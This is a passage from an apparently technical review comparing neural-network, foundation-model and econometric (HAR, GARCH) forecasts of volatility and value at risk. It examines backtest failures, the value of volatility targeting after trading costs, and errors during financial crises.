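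Most of this VaR loss would remain even with a perfect volatility forecast, because tomorrow's return would still be random. Suppose returns are normal and the volatility forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.36, too high half the time and too low the other half. QLIKE is then about 0.19, close to Log-HAR's one-day average in Brini's study, but the VaR loss is only 12% above its minimum. Cutting QLIKE by a tenth would therefore cut the VaR loss by about 1%.

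### Networks and linear models in VaR tests

Christensen and colleagues used filtered historical simulation to turn their one-day forecasts for 29 Dow Jones shares into 5% VaRs. The benchmark in both halves of the table is HAR with its usual three inputs. The last column shows the number of shares for which Kupiec's test rejected the model. The test would reject a correct model for one or two shares by chance.

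| Model | Inputs | VaR loss ratio to HAR | Exceedance rate | Shares failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 3 | 1.000 | 5.3% | 5 |
| Log-HAR | 3 | 1.025 | 4.7% | 3 |
| Network, 6 units | 3 | 1.000 | 6.5% | 15 |
| Network, 14 units | 3 | 0.985 | 5.6% | 7 |
| Linear regression | 12 | 1.320 | 16.0% | 29 |
| Log-HAR | 12 | 0.995 | 4.7% | 4 |
| Random forest | 12 | 0.988 | 6.6% | 14 |
| Network, 6 units | 12 | 0.965 | 5.7% | 8 |
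| Network, 14 units | 12 | 0.965 | 5.0% | 10 |

With all twelve inputs, the six-unit network's lead over HAR was 3.5%, compared with 11.5% under MSE, and the differences between models were less often significant. With only HAR's three inputs, the best network's lead was 1.5%. The networks also failed Kupiec's test on more shares than HAR or Log-HAR did. Christensen and colleagues call machine learning "slightly worse" on this test, which seems to understate the gap, since the six-unit network failed on 15 shares and HAR on 5. The 14-unit network's exceedance rate averaged the ideal 5.0%, but this was because shares with too many exceedances offset others with too few.

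The linear regression with twelve inputs failed on every share, probably because it overfitted. A model that fits the training days too closely makes their scaled returns less extreme than those on later days, so its VaR is too low. A milder form of the same problem could explain why losses exceeded the networks' VaR too often. The exercise also appears to leave out overnight losses, since the chart of Apple's VaR uses returns from market open to close.

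Kilic ran a similar test of 1% VaR on the S&P 500 from 2006 to 2025. With ten-year training windows, the one-day exceedance rates were 1.48% for HAR, 1.39% for the feedforward network and 1.42% for the LSTM, all significantly above the 1% target. He also scored VaR jointly with expected shortfall, the average loss on days when the loss exceeds VaR. HAR scored significantly better than all five machine-learning models at the one-day and one-week horizons.

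Pretrained models can forecast the quantiles of returns directly. In *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting* (2024), a fine-tuned TimesFM beat a score-driven volatility model at the 1%, 5% and 10% levels and at least matched it at 2.5%. It also beat TimesFM without fine-tuning. However, plain quantiles of past returns beat the score-driven model on Kupiec's test, so that model may have been a weak benchmark.

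### GARCH(1,1) itself

*Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Management in Financial Risk Forecasting and Compliance* (2025) makes the most direct recent comparison with GARCH(1,1), using the 5% VaR of the S&P 500 on 1,257 days from 2020 to 2024. Losses exceeded the VaR from a GARCH(1,1) with t-distributed shocks on 10.3% of days, compared with 5.4% for an LSTM. Kupiec's test overwhelmingly rejected the GARCH model and did not reject the LSTM.

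The GARCH result is hard to believe, because it would require volatility forecasts that were about a quarter too low on average. The independence test found no significant clustering, which suggests that the forecasts followed volatility well enough but that VaR was too low overall. Mistakenly scaling the t quantile to unit variance twice could explain this, though that is only a guess. With five degrees of freedom, the second scaling would lower VaR by 23%.

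The LSTM's result says little about volatility forecasting either. It forecast the average return, and its VaR came from resampling past forecast errors.

*Standard and stressed value at risk forecasting using dynamic Bayesian networks* (2025) tested GARCH(1,1) forecasts of the ten-day 1% VaR of the S&P 500 from March 1991 to February 2020. It compared them mainly with forecasts from Bayesian networks, which are graphs of probabilities and unrelated to neural networks. Losses never exceeded the GARCH(1,1) forecast with normal shocks, and they exceeded it four times with a skewed t-distribution. A model whose forecast is never exceeded over such a long period overstates the risk, so a bank using it would hold too much capital. With a correct model, losses would exceed the forecast about seven times if the ten-day periods were separate. If the periods overlapped, the expected number would be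 about 73, and both versions of GARCH(1,1) greatly overstated the risk.

There is no good evidence yet that a neural network forecasts value at risk (VaR) better than a properly fitted GARCH(1,1) using the same daily returns.

### Volatility targeting

An investor who targets constant volatility holds less of an asset when its forecast volatility is high and more when it is low. Brini used this strategy to value the forecasts for his 50 assets. The investor holds one asset at a time, along with a risk-free account, and puts a fraction $x$ of wealth into the asset:

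$$x = \frac{20\%}{\text{forecast annual volatility}}$$

If forecast volatility is 16% a year, the investor borrows to hold 125% of their wealth in the asset, and if it rises to 32%, they cut the holding to 62.5%.

The exercise assumes that the asset's expected return above the risk-free rate is always 0.4 times its volatility, and that the investor dislikes variance to a particular degree (a relative risk aversion of 2). The value of a forecast, in percent of wealth a year, then simplifies to

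$$U = 4\left[1 - \left(\frac{\sigma}{\hat\sigma} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is actual volatility. A perfect forecast is worth 4% a year. Because the error is squared, moderate mistakes cost little. A forecast that is 10% too low costs 0.05% a year and one that is 10% too high costs 0.03%.

The table shows how many basis points (hundredths of a percent of wealth) a year an investor would gain by switching from Log-HAR's one-day forecasts. With full costs, the investor moves all the way to the new target every day and pays the bid–ask spread. With gradual trading, the investor moves 15% of the way each day and pays the same spread.

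| Forecast | No trading costs | Full costs | Gradual trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTM | 2.1 | 20.7 | 6.8 |
| Average of TTM and Log-HAR | 1.6 | 12.3 | 4.0 |
| Multiplicative error model (MEM) | −0.4 | 17.1 | 0.8 |
| Chronos-Bolt, small | −4.0 | 22.5 | −2.4 |
| Lag-Llama | −22.2 | −16.6 | −12.0 |
| Perfect forecast | 45.5 | −95.4 | 0.3 |

Before costs, TTM's advantage was statistically significant but tiny, at two basis points a year. That is worth 2 dollars a year on a holding of 10,000 dollars, or 2 million on a fund of 10 billion. At a one-month horizon, the gain was 0.5 basis points and not statistically significant.

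TTM's larger gain after costs comes mainly from smoother forecasts, which require less trading. An investor using TTM traded about 24 times total wealth a year, compared with 29 for Log-HAR. The GARCH-like MEM also produces smooth forecasts and gave most of the same gain with three parameters. Even a perfect forecast did worse than Log-HAR after full costs, because following it required trading 73 times total wealth a year.

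Trading more slowly added much more value than changing the model. An investor who kept Log-HAR but switched from full to gradual trading gained 64 basis points a year, three times what TTM added under full costs.

The figures assume that expected returns rise in proportion to volatility. If they don't, the best holding is different. The figures also apply median spreads from May 2025 to January 2026 to the whole test, which leaves out the much higher cost of trading in March 2020. Using crisis spreads would probably favor smooth forecasts even more.

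Kilic used the same measure for the S&P 500, without trading costs. Neural networks trained on all earlier data were worth 0.1 to 0.5 basis points a year less than HAR for one-day forecasts and 2 to 5 basis points less for one-month forecasts. Branco and colleagues compared portfolios based on monthly forecasts for their ten share indices. Simpler models without extra predictors gave investors the most value, although those predictors had improved the daily and weekly forecasts.

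### Errors in a crisis

Averages like these could understate the value of a good model if the models differ most in crises. In Brini's formula, a day when volatility is three times the forecast costs about 6 basis points of wealth, as much as three years of TTM's advantage before costs. No model can foresee a sudden shock, but some adapt faster than others in the following days.

Kilic's results by period show how much this can matter. The table gives the mean squared error of one-day S&P 500 volatility forecasts made from past volatility alone, with ten-year training windows.

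| Period | HAR | Feedforward network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, December 2007 to June 2009 | 0.315 | 0.318 | 0.440 |
| European debt crisis, 2010 to June 2013 | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Pandemic, February to April 2020 | 0.865 | 0.846 | 1.475 |
| Inflation, June 2021 to December 2024 | 0.059 | 0.055 | 0.053 |

The LSTM's error was 10% lower than HAR's in the inflation period but 40% higher in the financial crisis and 71% higher in the pandemic. Over the whole test from 2006 to 2025, it was 17% higher. The financial crisis and the pandemic make up about 9% of the days but account for the entire 17% gap. On all other days, the two models had nearly equal errors.

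The feedforward network did much better. Its one-day forecasts were about as accurate as HAR's in both crises, but its one-month error in the pandemic was 41% higher than HAR's. In Christensen and colleagues' study, networks with extra predictors beat HAR even on the most volatile tenth of days, but by less than on calmer days. Averages can hide large differences, as the crisis argument holds, but those differences don't favor networks in general, and the largest one here is the harm done by a network that adapts badly.

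*Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting* reports the best result for a neural model in a crisis. It tested forecasts of 2.5% VaR and expected shortfall on eight share indices. In the first half of 2020, one neural version had the lowest joint loss for the two measures on every index. Over the longer period from January 2020 to May 2026, the models performed almost equally on VaR alone, and a standard score-driven model with a t-distribution stayed in the model confidence set for all eight indices.

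That period has only about 120 days per market, so losses would exceed a correct 2.5% VaR about three times in each. The winning version had received the least training. Over the full period, its forecasts of the whole return distribution were poor enough to be excluded from the confidence set in every market. In the FTSE, the one market the paper examines in detail, its forecasts had the fattest tails of the neural versions. It may have won in 2020 because it always allowed for very large losses, rather than because it forecast volatility better during the crisis.
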